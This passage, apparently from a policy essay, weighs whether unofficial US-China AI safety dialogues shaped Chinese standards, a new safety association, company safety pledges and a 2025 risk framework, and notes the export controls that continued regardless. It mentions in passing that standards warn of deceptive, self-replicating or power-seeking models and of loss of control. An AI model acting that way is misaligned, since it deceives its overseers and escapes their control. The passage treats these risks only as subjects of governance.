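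The resemblance is close, but the same committee had written about the subject before. In late February 2024, shortly before the scientists met in Beijing, it issued a standard telling providers to watch for deceptive or self-replicating models, so the scientists' red lines cannot have inspired that standard. The first IDAIS statement, from Ditchley in October 2023, came early enough to have inspired it but did not define the red lines. The committee and the scientists probably both drew on published research about runaway AI, which was freely available in Beijing.

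The officials also had instructions from the Communist Party's Central Committee, which called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI safety. That is probably enough to explain why a standards body published a safety framework two months later. But the Party did not tell it to write about machines that seek power, so someone who knew the research must have suggested that part. Several of the Chinese scientists who signed the Beijing statement would have been obvious people to ask.

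A second version of the framework followed in September 2025 and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The scientists had issued their Shanghai statement only two months earlier, in July. That is a short time to change a national framework, and drafting must have begun before the meeting. The statement may have reassured the drafters, but it is unlikely to have been the source of the principle.

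### The safety association and the companies

The China AI Safety and Development Association has a clearer personal connection to the dialogues. Fu Ying, who had chaired the Chinese side of the talks with Brookings and signed the Beijing red lines, presented the association in Paris in February 2025. By then Britain, the United States and several other countries had AI safety institutes, and Fu would have noticed at the many international meetings she attended that Chinese experts had no equivalent body to speak for.

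But the association also gave the Chinese government a counterpart to the foreign institutes without the need for a new agency. Its state-linked members would not have joined without government approval. Dialogue may have taught the founders what foreigners expected of such an institute. It is harder to judge whether China would have set one up without the dialogue, but it probably would have, since a number of other countries were doing so.

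Company safety pledges are mixed evidence that dialogue shaped policy. Zhipu AI's chief executive signed the Beijing statement on red lines in March 2024, and the company joined the safety pledges at the Seoul summit two months later. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI met the scientists in Beijing, and his company joined the pledges later. ByteDance's head of research also signed the Beijing statement, but ByteDance did not join the pledges. The British and South Korean governments were also recruiting companies for Seoul, and a Chinese start-up with foreign customers had commercial reasons to accept.

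In December 2024 DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments, which included testing their models for dangerous behaviour. An industry alliance linked to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology organised the commitments. They resemble the Seoul pledges more than anything the scientists wrote. Nobody from DeepSeek had signed an IDAIS statement, so the company probably heard about the commitments from the alliance. If unofficial dialogue contributed, it did so indirectly, by helping to make such promises normal.

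The most convincing example is the risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. Its red lines cover most of the dangers on the Beijing list. The laboratory helped host an IDAIS meeting the same month, and Concordia AI's chief executive signed the resulting statement. The participants could use the idea in their own work, so they did not need to take it to an official.

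Even in this case, the source may have been the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and other Western developers had published from 2023 onward, which set thresholds for similar dangers. Concordia AI follows such documents as part of its work. Comparing drafts could show which source the authors used, or they could say so themselves.

It is *plausible* that dialogue shaped Chinese rules and company conduct. The case is strongest for the Shanghai framework, weaker for the association, and weakest for the national standards and the industry-wide commitments, where the Party, the ministries and the Seoul summit are simpler explanations.

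### What dialogue did not prevent

Technology restrictions continued before and after every summit. Shortly before Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo alleging large-scale Chinese theft of American companies' best AI models, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports. American security agencies made the same accusation against named companies two weeks before the September talks.

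The pattern was the same around the Shenzhen summit. The United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about it on 16 November, a Chinese spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive" circles (translated from China News Service, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). The rule on Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres took effect while the two presidents were meeting. Five days later the United States put several South-East Asian companies on its export blacklist, including one linked to Alibaba, according to Caixin.

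Not all of this can reasonably be counted as a failure of track two, because few of the dialogues set out to change export controls, and American officials impose them for reasons that friendlier talks would not remove. Xiao made a narrower request, that governments avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue, and Washington did not follow it. Experts who can get an incident channel onto an agenda may have no influence over when the Commerce Department issues new restrictions.

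The governments kept the two subjects apart. Wang reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not on the September agenda. Chinese officials attended despite the accusations against their companies. This separation avoided the clash of agendas that had spoiled the Geneva round. Experts in the unofficial dialogues knew about that clash and may have suggested the separation, but a simpler possibility is that the officials remembered Geneva and made the choice themselves.
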